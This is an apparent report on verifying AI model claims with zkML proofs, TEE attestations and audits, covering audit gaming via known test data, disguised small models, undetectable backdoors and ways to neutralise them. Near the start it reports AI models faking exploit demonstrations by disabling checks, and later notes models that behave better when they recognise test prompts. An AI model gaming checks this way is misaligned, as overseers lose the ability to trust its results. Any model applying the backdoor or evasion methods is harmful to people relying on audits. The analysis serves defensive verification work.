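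AI systems now also help search for faults. zkSecurity's AI auditor found the OpenVM fault after more than nine hours of scanning, and people then confirmed it. Simpler use of general models on the same code had found nothing exploitable. When zkSecurity asked models to demonstrate suspected faults, the models often wrote attacks that appeared to work only because they had disabled checks or altered the surrounding code. On a benchmark of known faults, another zkSecurity AI tool found up to 66 of 70 when pointed at the faulty circuits, but at most 40 of 56 when it had to search whole codebases.

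The Ethereum Foundation is funding a project that aims to make zkVMs bug-free by 2027. Purpose-built zkML provers such as FlashProve have their own circuits and verifiers, which would need the same work.

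## Can a valid proof or audit certify a model that lacks the property?

A company can pass a correctly computed audit with a model that fails in use, without forging anything or exploiting a bug in a circuit. If it sees the test data before it has to commit to a model, it can train one that does well on those data and badly on everything else, then produce a valid proof of its score.

The hospital wants to know how often the model will be wrong about future patients. The auditor can only measure ê, the share of wrong answers on a test set, which is 1 minus the accuracy defined earlier. The hospital cares about a different number:

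e = P(h(x) ≠ y)

The error rate e is the probability that model h gives a wrong answer, h(x) ≠ y, on a new record from the same population, where x is the input and y is the correct answer. The error rate on the test records, ê, is normally a good estimate of e because those records are a random sample that had no influence on the model. If the company builds the model around the test records, ê may be nearly unrelated to e.

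### Seeing the test in advance

Luck and colleagues studied this gap in audits that use zero-knowledge proofs. They assume that the company is completely untrusted and can choose any weights and training data. They also assume that the auditor follows the protocol but isn't allowed to see the weights or training data, and so can't search them for signs of manipulation.

Companies often know the test data beforehand, because many audits use public benchmarks and a business that audits a supplier's model typically shows the supplier the data. A company can then choose training data that makes its model pass the audit without having the property, and the commitment and the proof will still work as intended. A further proof that the company trained the model correctly wouldn't help, because the company did train it correctly on that data.

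Luck and colleagues tested the idea on six public datasets, mostly with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple comparisons. They usually gave the company 1,000 audit records and set aside 30% of each dataset as fresh data. They measured fairness by comparing the shares of men and women who received a positive answer. The gap between these shares ranges from 0, when they are equal, to 1, when everyone in one group and nobody in the other received a positive answer. The table shows what the company could achieve.

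| Measure | Model | On the audit data | On fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decision tree | Over 99% | Under 30% |
| Gap between men and women | Decision tree | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |
| Share of insurance claims denied | Decision tree | About the same as an honest model | Close to 100% |
| Accuracy | Neural network | 88.8% | 69.8% |

The third row simulates an insurer that saves money by denying claims, using employment records in place of real claims. It is the most realistic case because the insurer profits from the bad answers. The tree in the first row must be wrong by design, since its accuracy on yes-or-no questions is below 30%, worse than tossing a coin. Few companies would want such a model, but it shows how far apart the two numbers can be.

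The result for neural networks is weaker. The network in the table would fail an audit that required 95% accuracy, and Luck and colleagues call their network experiments preliminary. They did not test a language model. However, their attacks on decision trees also worked when the company knew only a small part of the audit data.

An auditor can use a zero-knowledge proof to compare the company's training data with the audit data without seeing the training data, but the forged data passed this check. In one comparison of average ages, the test statistic was 0.003 for forged data and 0.65 for honest data, where 0 means identical averages. An auditor could find such a close match suspicious, but the company can make the match less close at some risk of failing the audit. Luck and colleagues proved that a broad class of tests, including comparisons of averages, can miss the forgery. They leave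 open whether some other test would detect it.

### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for private audits and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six have a clear problem. Confidential-PROFITT, which certifies the fairness of decision trees, assumes that the company commits to its real training data. P2NIA lets the company supply both the test data and the model's answers, with no cryptographic proof that the answers came from the model. Confidential-DPproof, which certifies a privacy method, has a different weakness, described below.

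The other three are zkCNN, ezDPS and a scheme for decision trees. None of the papers specifies exactly when the company sees the test data, but all three suggest using public datasets, which would make the audits vulnerable. An auditor could use the same proofs safely by withholding the test data until the company had committed to its model.

A scheme by Daniel Kang and colleagues already has this order. FairProof avoids test sets by certifying the fairness of each individual decision, so it can't offer any assurance before the service starts. OATH keeps checking fairness on customers' real queries. Its rating as resistant seems generous, because its initial certification has the same weakness if the company supplies the data, and only the later checks make up for it.

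All the vulnerable schemes except P2NIA use cryptographic proofs, and Luck and colleagues do not suggest that these proofs are broken. Soundness concerns a statement about one particular dataset. That statement is true, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a statement about future patients.

### Commit first, then test

The remedy is to choose the test data independently of the model and its training data. The simplest way is to draw them after the company has committed.

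| Day | The company sees the data first | The company commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The auditor releases the test records | The company commits to its model |
| Tuesday | The company trains a model to suit them and commits to it | The auditor draws new records at random and releases them |
| Wednesday | The company proves a score of 99% | The company proves its score |
| Thursday | The hospital starts using a model that is usually wrong | The hospital starts using a model about as accurate as its score |

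Luck and colleagues turned this order into a protocol with a formal guarantee. The auditor picks an acceptable error rate t and a margin δ, and passes the model if its error on the test records is at most t + δ. Then:

- a model whose true error is at most t passes;
- a model whose true error is above t + 2δ fails.

With n test records and a margin of δ, each statement has a probability of at most 2e^(−2nδ²) of being wrong, apart from the tiny chance that the proof system or the commitment fails. This bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of a random sample differs from the true average by more than a given margin. With 10,000 records and a margin of 2 percentage points, the bound is about 0.07%. Halving the margin while keeping the same bound requires four times as many records.

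The margin can exclude models that are accurate enough. Suppose the hospital wants assurance that the true accuracy is at least 95%. With 10,000 records and the same margin, the auditor has to set the pass mark at 97%, and a model with 96% true accuracy would almost certainly fail. With 40,000 records, the pass mark drops to 96%.

Certifying fairness takes more data, because the guarantee depends on how many records come from the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample needs about 200,000 records to include 10,000 from the group. Even with that sample and the same 2-point margin, the true gap between the groups could be 8 percentage points above the target.

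The auditor also has to count attempts, because a company could keep submitting bad models. If each model is tested on new data, each might have up to a 0.07% chance of passing. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one had passed could be close to a half.

The protocol shows the test records to the company, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for another model or a new version of this one. The auditor can gather new records each time, check customers' real queries, or use secure multiparty computation, a set of methods for computing on data that each side keeps secret. Producing the proof is less of an obstacle than it used to be. FlashProve, the prover described earlier, would take about 25 hours on one GPU to process 10,000 records of 1,000 tokens each, if each record needed only a one-token answer. Finding and labelling 10,000 new patient records for every update may be harder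 than producing the proof.

The guarantee holds only for the population the auditor samples from. For example, a sample from large city hospitals is poor evidence of how a model performs in a rural clinic. A model could also recognise test prompts that look different from real ones and behave better during the audit.

### One patient, many records

Confidential-DPproof lets a company prove that it trained a model with differential privacy, which limits what the model can reveal about any one record. In the simplest version, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy.

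Luck and colleagues point out that this protects each record, while patients care about how well each person is protected. If the company's data contain k copies of a patient's record, the limit for that patient weakens to e^(kε). With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7 for one copy and about 22,000 for ten. The company's proof is still valid because the company followed the training method correctly, but it is misleading about how well that patient is protected.

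This attack doesn't require knowledge of the audit data, so committing first doesn't prevent it. The company chooses the training data, and an auditor can't replace it with a fresh sample. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records, and the company could prove that each record carried a different person's signature. They haven't built such a system, and their privacy argument is theoretical. They didn't measure how much a model would reveal.

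### A small model behind a large one

A proof can also give a false impression of a model's size. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a company can declare a large architecture but choose weights that make it behave exactly like a much smaller model. The company answers customers with the smaller model and, when asked for a proof, produces one for the large architecture. The proof is valid because the large model would have given the same answer.

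The zkML proof described earlier shows that the committed weights, placed in the declared architecture, produce the answer. It doesn't show how the company calculated that answer, so a proof about a large model doesn't show that anybody ran a large model. Gong and colleagues call this the effort gap.

In the test, the company ran a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 (the number of values that represent each token), but declared 12 layers and a width of 1,024. A genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small one to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. The disguised model was as fast as the undisguised small model and produced identical output. Its proofs were the same size as the genuine large model's and took almost the same time to produce, so the hospital couldn't use them to tell the two apart.

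The deception saves money mainly under the arrangement discussed earlier, in which the company proves only occasional or disputed answers. For each proof, the company pays the full cost of proving the large model, which in this test took nearly five times as long as proving the small one. If it had to prove every answer, the saving on the service would be small compared with the cost of the proofs.

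The attack applies only when the weights are private and the customer has just a commitment to them. If the weights are public, anyone can inspect them and see that much of the model does no useful work. If the hospital expects a particular reference model and checks the commitment against it, the company can't substitute weights it chose itself. Gong and colleagues therefore exclude both cases.

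The conference reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers have much reason to exaggerate a model's size. Customers usually judge a model by the quality of its answers, so a large exaggeration may be noticeable and a small one may not save much money. Gong and colleagues reply that even modest savings add up in a large service. The reviewers' objection is convincing in the hospital's case, because an audit score for the disguised model would still be accurate. Declared size matters more when a price or a rule depends on parameter count.

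People do misread these proofs this way. Gong and colleagues quote glossaries from two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, that say zkML certificates include a model's size. Requiring the company to prove that its weights aren't all zero would add work without solving the problem, because other weights could have the same effect. Difficult test questions could make cheating riskier but wouldn't rule it out.

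### Backdoors that an inspector can't find

Even fresh, random test data are unlikely to reveal a fault that almost no ordinary input triggers. One such fault is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control a model's answers by making small changes to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a model for approving loans. The supplier could secretly charge applicants to learn which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to guarantee approval.

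They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. The exact meaning depends on the inspector's access to the model, and they proved two results.

- With queries only: a company can put a backdoor into any model so that nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original. This assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.
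- With the weights and training data: a company can hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of network that rely on random features. It follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One construction assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a small pattern hidden in random data.

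The query result supports inspectability, because someone who has the weights may be able to see the hidden mechanism. The result for inspectors with full access is more troubling for a tier system, because even complete openness can't always rule out a backdoor. That result covers only simple networks, though, not the language model that the hospital uses.

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a weakness in the lattice construction, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides, so the key gives its owner no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's own construction does give the owner such power, and it works for deep networks. The owner can change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same, which could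 make a harmful input look like a harmless one. Nobody without the key can feasibly find such a pair of inputs.

This construction requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs within a limited range. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can beat guessing by at most on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a reduction from 10,000 numbers to 100, that is about 0.1, so the inspector may still have a slight advantage.

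*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary image classifiers and recommends neutralising backdoors instead of trying to detect them. For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier construction that depends on a form of code scrambling far too inefficient for practical use. This line of work therefore has not produced a practical backdoor for large language models that carries this kind of mathematical guarantee.

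Inspectors are in a better position when the attacker can only tamper with the labels in the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender with the weights can then reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor. If a training method can learn the rule from a given number of labelled examples, the defender can use that method to learn it from the same number. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and getting them may be the hardest part. The result doesn't cover tampering with the weights or the random numbers used in training, and a dishonest developer can do either.

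### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If inspection can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, the hospital could try to make any backdoor useless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered several ways to do this. Further training may leave a backdoor intact, as it can with the kind based on digital signatures. Adding random noise to each input can help, but only if the hospital knows roughly how much the backdoor changes the input. An attacker who knows about the noise can also prepare for it.

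A company could also prove that it trained the model correctly. Tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough to plant some backdoors, so the customer or several parties together would have to supply those numbers, or the company would have to prove that it drew them fairly. Even then, the proof works only if the company is carrying out an agreed computation. A hospital that relies on the company's expertise to choose the data and training method gets much less protection.

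Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Suppose the correct answers are known to be proportional to the input. The correct answer for 7 is then the sum of the correct answers for 12 and −5. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer for 7, so the customer asks the model about 12 and −5 instead and adds the answers. The customer splits the number at random, so the attacker can't predict which two inputs the model will receive. If the model is right about most inputs, the customer can repeat this with other splits and combine the results.

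They proved that such methods work when the correct answers are close to certain mathematical patterns, including linear formulas, polynomials and shallow decision trees. No formula of this kind is known for summarising a patient's record. The methods only require querying the model, so where they work, they work equally well for private and open models.

These results weaken one reason for putting open models in a higher tier. With public weights, outsiders can run their own tests, retrain the model and look for many ordinary backdoors, but they can't rule out one that the developer deliberately hid. If a tier is supposed to protect against a dishonest developer, it should also depend on who trained the model and who controlled the random numbers. Otherwise, the hospital could take "anyone can inspect it" to mean that somebody has ruled out a backdoor.

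### Do the same limits apply inside a TEE?

A TEE could also produce the misleading 99% score with a valid signature. For example, the audit prototype of Schnabl and colleagues used public benchmarks, so a company could train a model to score well on them.

A TEE has one advantage here, because it can keep the test questions secret from the company during and after the audit. If the auditor uses private questions and the TEE releases only an overall score, the auditor may be able to reuse them. Each score still reveals a little about the questions, so a company that can submit many models could gradually learn from the results. The secrecy also depends on the hardware, since a company that can read the TEE's memory can read the questions.

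The privacy problem also applies here, because an attestation that training followed the right method doesn't show that each person appears only once in the training data. The program in the TEE could reject exact copies but might miss slightly altered records of the same patient.

A TEE offers better protection against a disguised small model. If the measured program carries out every step of the declared architecture, the company has to do all the computation and saves nothing, although its claim about the model's size could still mislead. Gong and colleagues suggest TEEs as a defence for this reason, but note that they depend on proprietary hardware that has its own weaknesses. An auditor's program inside a TEE can also search the unencrypted weights for large parts that do nothing, without showing the weights to the auditor.

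Running the inspection inside a TEE doesn't help with undetectable backdoors. The theorems cover every efficient algorithm, including an audit program that runs in protected memory. A TEE could be more useful during training, when an approved program could draw the random numbers so that the company can't choose them. This would block backdoors that depend on tampering with those numbers, but not ones the company introduces through its choice of data or through an approved program that nobody has checked carefully.

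## Which assumptions does each kind of evidence need, and does combining them help?

Direct inspection, TEE attestations and zkML proofs depend on different people and technology, so a company that can defeat one of them may be unable to defeat another. Combining them helps if the company has to pass every check and no single fault defeats them all. It doesn't help with a claim that only one of them supports. Adding a zkML proof to an attestation gives the hospital more reason to believe it is getting the audited model, but no further reason to believe its prompts stay private.

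| | Direct inspection | TEE attestation | zkML proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | The inspector, unless others can repeat the work, and whoever says that the service runs the inspected model | The chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the server | Nobody, except the makers of the secret setup that some systems need |
| What must be correct | The tests and the tools that run them | The chip, its firmware, the measured program, the verifier and the signature scheme | The circuit, the compiler, the proof system and the verifier |
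| Who could defeat it | A developer who hides a backdoor, or a company that serves other weights | Someone who opens a server with an accepted chip, a host that exploits an unpatched flaw, or an insider at the manufacturer | A company that finds a bug, or anyone who kept the setup's secret number |
| Would anyone notice? | Often, if the weights are public, but not with an undetectable backdoor | Probably not, because a forged report looks valid | Probably not, because a forged proof looks valid |
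| How to withdraw trust | Strike the model from the approved list | Revoke the key, require newer firmware or drop the chip from the allowlist | Replace the faulty part and demand new proofs |

Direct inspection requires the least trust when the weights are public, since anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test. But the inspected weights also have to be the ones in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which further training on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, could undo a model's safety training. Inspecting the published weights therefore gives poor evidence about a copy that someone has since adapted. Nobody can recall an open model either, so if researchers find a fault in it, the hospital can stop using it, but other people's copies will keep working.

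Gloria Z considers the origin of the signing keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA create or certify these keys, so an insider at one of these companies could forge reports without physical access to a server. Guards at the data centre can't reduce this risk, but a zkML proof avoids it.

### How much does a pass tell the hospital?

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are not measurements. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 providers are honest and always pass a check, while each of the 100 dishonest ones passes with probability f. The probability that a provider is honest, given that it passed, is

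P(honest | pass) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1f)

Before any check, the hospital's confidence in a provider is 90%. The table shows how a pass changes it.

| Check | Dishonest providers that pass, on average | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One check, f = 0.01 | 1 | 99.9% |
| One check, f = 0.5 | 50 | 94.7% |
| One check, f = 1 | 100 | 90% |
| Two independent checks, both required, f = 0.5 each | 25 | 97.3% |
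| Two checks with one shared point of failure, f = 0.5 each | 50 | 94.7% |
| Either of two independent checks, f = 0.5 each | 75 | 92.3% |

If every dishonest provider passes a check (f = 1), the hospital learns nothing from it, however sophisticated the check is. If two checks are independent and each passes half of the dishonest providers, then out of 100 dishonest providers, 50 pass the first check and 25 pass both. But if the same stolen key defeats both checks, all 50 that pass the first also pass the second.

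The last row matters when designing a tier, because a rule that accepts either an attestation or a proof lets a dishonest company choose whichever it can forge. Such a rule is weaker than requiring one particular check. Hu and Rong's level for high-impact actions lists attestation, zero-knowledge proof and agreement among validators as alternatives. A hospital that adopted such a rule would get only the protection of whichever option is easiest to fake.

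Adding checks can't compensate for a fault they all share. If 30 of the dishonest providers have a key that defeats every check, those 30 will always pass, so confidence that a passing provider is honest can't exceed 900/930, or 96.8%.

Honest providers don't always pass in practice. For example, a provider that runs a floating-point model may be unable to prove its answer using a fixed-point copy. If 10% of the honest providers failed a check with f = 0.5, about 140 providers would fail in total, and 90 of them would be honest. A failed check is a good reason to withhold a dangerous permission, but in this example it wouldn't justify accusing the provider of fraud.

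The value of f also depends on who is trying to cheat. For an attestation, f is higher for a company that owns its servers than for one that rents them, so the hospital shouldn't use the same figure for both. When researchers publish a new attack, f rises for the companies that can carry it out, even though the share of honest providers hasn't changed.

### Checks that fail together

Two checks can be dependent even if they use unrelated technology. Suppose half of the dishonest providers employ experts who can defeat any check and the other half can't defeat any. Each check then has f = 0.5, but requiring two checks still lets 50 dishonest providers through. A company able to forge an attestation may also be unusually good at finding bugs in circuits, so the 97.3% figure is probably optimistic.

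TEE.fail used a borrowed GPU report to show that even signatures from two manufacturers can fail together. An attestation and a zkML proof are more independent, because stealing a chip's key doesn't help anyone prove a false statement. But they can still depend on the same verification program, the same list of approved models or the same audit behind that list. If the company trained its model on the test questions, the attestation and the proof will both link the service to the same misleading score.

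Many combinations of evidence support different claims rather than checking the same claim twice. For example, an audit and an attestation support different claims, and the hospital needs both to be right. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right only about 90% of the time. A second check on the same claim makes a false belief less likely, but each additional claim that the conclusion depends on adds another way for it to be wrong.

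Gomes argues for combining four layers of protection: hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. Gomes matches these layers to five threats from open models and finds that no single layer covers all five. Hardware can restrict what runs on a chip but can't make an organisation accountable. Liability gives companies a reason to act responsibly but has little effect on people who misuse a model without a commercial motive.

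This is a good argument for using more than one layer, but it doesn't show that the layers fail independently. To counter secret large-scale use of a model, Gomes proposes chip attestation and liability for platforms that host unattested systems. A forged attestation would defeat the chip attestation and also make liability hard to apply, because the platform would appear to have complied. Audits and monitoring of the service could still catch the deception if they didn't rely on the same attestation.

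### A mathematical weakness could affect both

Attestations rely on digital signatures, and the zkML systems described earlier rely on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the US standards agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

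The statement names no algorithm and doesn't mention attestation or zero-knowledge proofs, so the hospital can't tell from it whether the signatures and proofs described here are weak or safe. In an earlier statement, three US government bodies (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) also didn't name the affected algorithms, and they reported no "immediate and widespread threat".

Outside experts have tried to learn more from guidance that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance is mainly for classified and military networks and tells their operators to find and remove unapproved methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes its list of methods to look for. The list includes pairing-based cryptography, which many zero-knowledge verifiers use, and signatures based on elliptic curves other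 than the large curves P-384 and P-521.

Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cites as further evidence that Chrome and Mozilla have announced moves away from P-256. Hurst is right that the list alone isn't enough to establish a new attack. The browser changes make Valsorda's reading more plausible, but they don't show how many resources an attack would take or whether it works against attestation keys.

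The hospital can still ask which algorithms its evidence uses. It has to check the algorithm behind every signature from the quote up to the manufacturer's own certificate, because someone who can forge any one of those signatures can build a false chain from that point down. It also has to ask what the proof system assumes. If the quote and the proof both depended on the same kind of elliptic curve, one mathematical discovery could defeat both checks, even though they look independent. A proof system built only on hash functions wouldn't share that weakness.

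A broken signature scheme would be worse than a stolen key, because the forger wouldn't need to open a server and the manufacturer couldn't solve the problem by revoking one chip's certificate. If the method that protects the hospital's connection also failed, anyone who had recorded its encrypted prompts could read them, and a new attestation couldn't make those prompts private again.

Changing algorithms is harder in hardware than in software. Garrett's example is TPMs, separate security chips that store keys and measurements. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA. TEEs are different devices, but an owner would face a similar problem if a processor could sign its reports only with a broken algorithm. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption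 for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

New signature schemes can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in production. A chip designed to last many years would benefit from a replaceable signature algorithm.

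### A commercial cheat and a state

A company that substitutes a cheaper model does so to save money, so an attack is worthwhile only if the savings exceed the expense of carrying it out plus the expected losses if an employee talks or a customer sues. A guarded cloud data centre, strict patching and occasional zkML proofs could make most such schemes unprofitable, though still possible.

A state might want something much more valuable than lower costs. Gloria Z considers a government that might secretly train a model forbidden by an international treaty restricting AI. Such a government may control the data centre, have physical access to the chips before any inspection, put pressure on the chips' manufacturers, and have a large intelligence service. For an attestation from that government's own machines, f in the earlier example could be close to 1.

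Gloria Z sees hardware auditability as the biggest problem. Outsiders can read a program's source code and compile it themselves, but they can't do the same with a chip, because its design, supply chain and manufacture are largely hidden. An inspector could visit the factory under a treaty, but every other country would then have to trust the inspector instead of the manufacturer.

Publishing chip designs would help because outsiders could search them for mistakes and deliberate weaknesses. They would still need a way to confirm that the factory built the published design. Gloria Z lists OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as open designs or projects to develop them, and notes that some have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks.

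The keys need a separate solution. One option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing differences. The manufacturer then doesn't have to create and insert a secret key, but somebody still has to record which identities belong to genuine chips. Another option is to require signatures from several parties. Gloria Z thinks a treaty that depended only on manufacturers in one country would probably be unacceptable. If two rival countries each controlled one of the required keys, neither could forge a report alone, which is the kind of independence the earlier calculation depends on.

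A zkML proof would remove the chip manufacturer's influence over the evidence, but a state may know of mathematical weaknesses that it hasn't disclosed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found, and says that only people with access to classified information can answer. Whether or not the agency knew, a public record of failed attacks is weaker evidence when the adversary keeps its successful ones secret.

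Gloria Z nevertheless makes a strong case for TEEs. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them because customers want private AI, so companies have a commercial reason to build tools that inspectors could reuse. The program inside a TEE can also apply safety filters and access rules to every prompt without letting staff read the conversations. An inspector would check that program instead of users' messages, so a treaty would require less surveillance.

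This argument works best for software. WhatsApp's customers and a treaty inspector both benefit when Meta measures every important file or publishes more of its code. The argument is weaker for the deeper hardware problems, because few customers will pay extra for protection from a government that can influence a chip factory. Gloria Z acknowledges that companies gain little from defending against such extreme adversaries. The analysis calls security flaws in TEEs "numerous and fixable", but it also lists trust in the manufacturers' keys among the problems with no settled design. Today's TEEs are therefore much better suited to catching a dishonest supplier than to verifying a treaty between rivals.

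### Workloads outside the attested machine

An attestation describes only one virtual machine on a server. The hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine with another model and no safety filters. The two machines are isolated, so the first can't report what the second is doing. Both could produce genuine attestations, and the operator could show the inspector only one.

The hospital can largely ignore this problem if its prompts go to the correct machine. A treaty inspector can't, because the treaty may forbid certain work anywhere in the data centre. Gloria Z separates three requirements for an operator's declarations: they must be accurate, the declared work must follow the rules, and the declarations must be complete. Attestations and zkML proofs can support the first two, but they don't show that the operator did nothing else, however many valid proofs it supplies.

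A small omission can be serious. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden 100 GPUs would need

10²⁴ / (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days at full speed, to perform 10²⁴ operations. That is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by MIRI, the research institute whose fellowship supported Gloria Z's work. Real training would take longer because GPUs rarely run at full speed, but an inspector who accounted for 99% of the computing capacity could still miss a violation.

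Gloria Z suggests several further checks:

- Power and network meters can show whether activity in the building matches the declarations. Training and ordinary use of a model have different patterns.
- A memory challenge requires a GPU to calculate quickly with weights that it should already hold. If it has loaded something else, it can't fetch them in time.
- An inspector can pick encrypted traffic at random as it passes through a gateway. The operator then has to show which declared workload it belongs to and repeat the computation in a confidential virtual machine.
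- Counters inside a chip can measure how much work it does, although such counters have also leaked secrets from TEEs.

To hide work, an operator would have to produce a false account that is consistent across all of these checks. Because the checks depend on different equipment, they add more to an attestation than a second report from the same chip would. A hidden 1% may still be hard to distinguish from normal variation in meter readings, and none of the checks finds a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. Gloria Z lists complete accounting among the problems that still lack a settled design.

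### When somebody discloses a break

A tier has to change when its evidence loses value. The response depends on what failed.

| Disclosed problem | Immediate response | What could restore the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole one chip's key | Revoke the key and reject its reports | A new report from an unaffected chip |
| Firmware has a flaw with a patch | Reject older versions | A new report that proves the patch is in place, and new service keys |
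| Hardware has a flaw without a patch | Remove permissions that depend on the broken protection | Different hardware, or evidence that the attacker can't reach the server |
| A circuit or verifier accepts false statements | Stop accepting its proofs | New proofs from the corrected system |
| A signature algorithm is broken | Reject every chain that contains it | New keys and certificates with another algorithm |
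| The model has a backdoor | Strike its hash from the approved list | A different model and a new audit |

Expiry works even if nobody notices a problem, because evidence stops counting after a fixed time unless the company renews it. This limits the damage from an intruder who copies a temporary key once. It doesn't stop a forger who has a chip's signing key, because they can produce fresh reports until the manufacturer revokes that key. Short expiry periods therefore complement revocation but can't replace it.

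Gloria Z says that once a manufacturer has found and patched a flaw, verifiers should immediately treat machines with older firmware as insecure. This is the right default for dangerous actions, but it doesn't make evidence from before the patch reliable, because an attacker may have known about the flaw earlier. Fabricked, for example, was repaired months after it was discovered. Re-attestation shows only that the machine is now running the repaired version. If an attacker could have copied a service's private key before the repair, the company also has to replace that key.

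A downgrade lets a service keep the permissions that its remaining evidence supports. Suppose a flaw lets the server's operator read prompts but not change the model. The hospital should stop sending patient records, even though summarising them was only a middle-tier task, but it could still ask about visiting hours. If a different flaw let the company substitute the model while prompts stayed private, the hospital would have to suspend prescription changes first. A single trust score can't represent this difference, so the tier should record which claim each piece of evidence supports.

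Chrome plans a staged response for P-256. According to Garrett, the browser will stop trusting P-256 certificates that can vouch for other certificates, but will still accept P-256 certificates for individual websites. Someone who forged the first kind could impersonate any site, while someone who forged the second could impersonate only the sites it names. A TEE verifier could likewise give priority to the manufacturer's certificates, because their failure would affect every chip that relies on them.

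Some of the schemes described earlier contain rules like these. Hu and Rong reset trust when the weights or owner change, and Krishnan and colleagues restrict regulated work when the evidence log is unavailable. Virani's risk score includes doubts about the attestation, so raising that part of the score after a break could trigger more checks. WhatsApp has the most concrete rules, with expiry dates, minimum patch levels and a revocation list.

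Those arrangements still depend on someone deciding that a break is serious enough to act on. Meta controls WhatsApp's revocation list, and a company may hesitate to shut down its own service. A hospital that wants protection from its supplier should keep its own list of acceptable versions and keys, or give that job to an organisation that doesn't lose money when the service stops. The hospital also has to decide in advance how staff will work without the model, because staff with no alternative will be under pressure to keep accepting evidence they know is unreliable.
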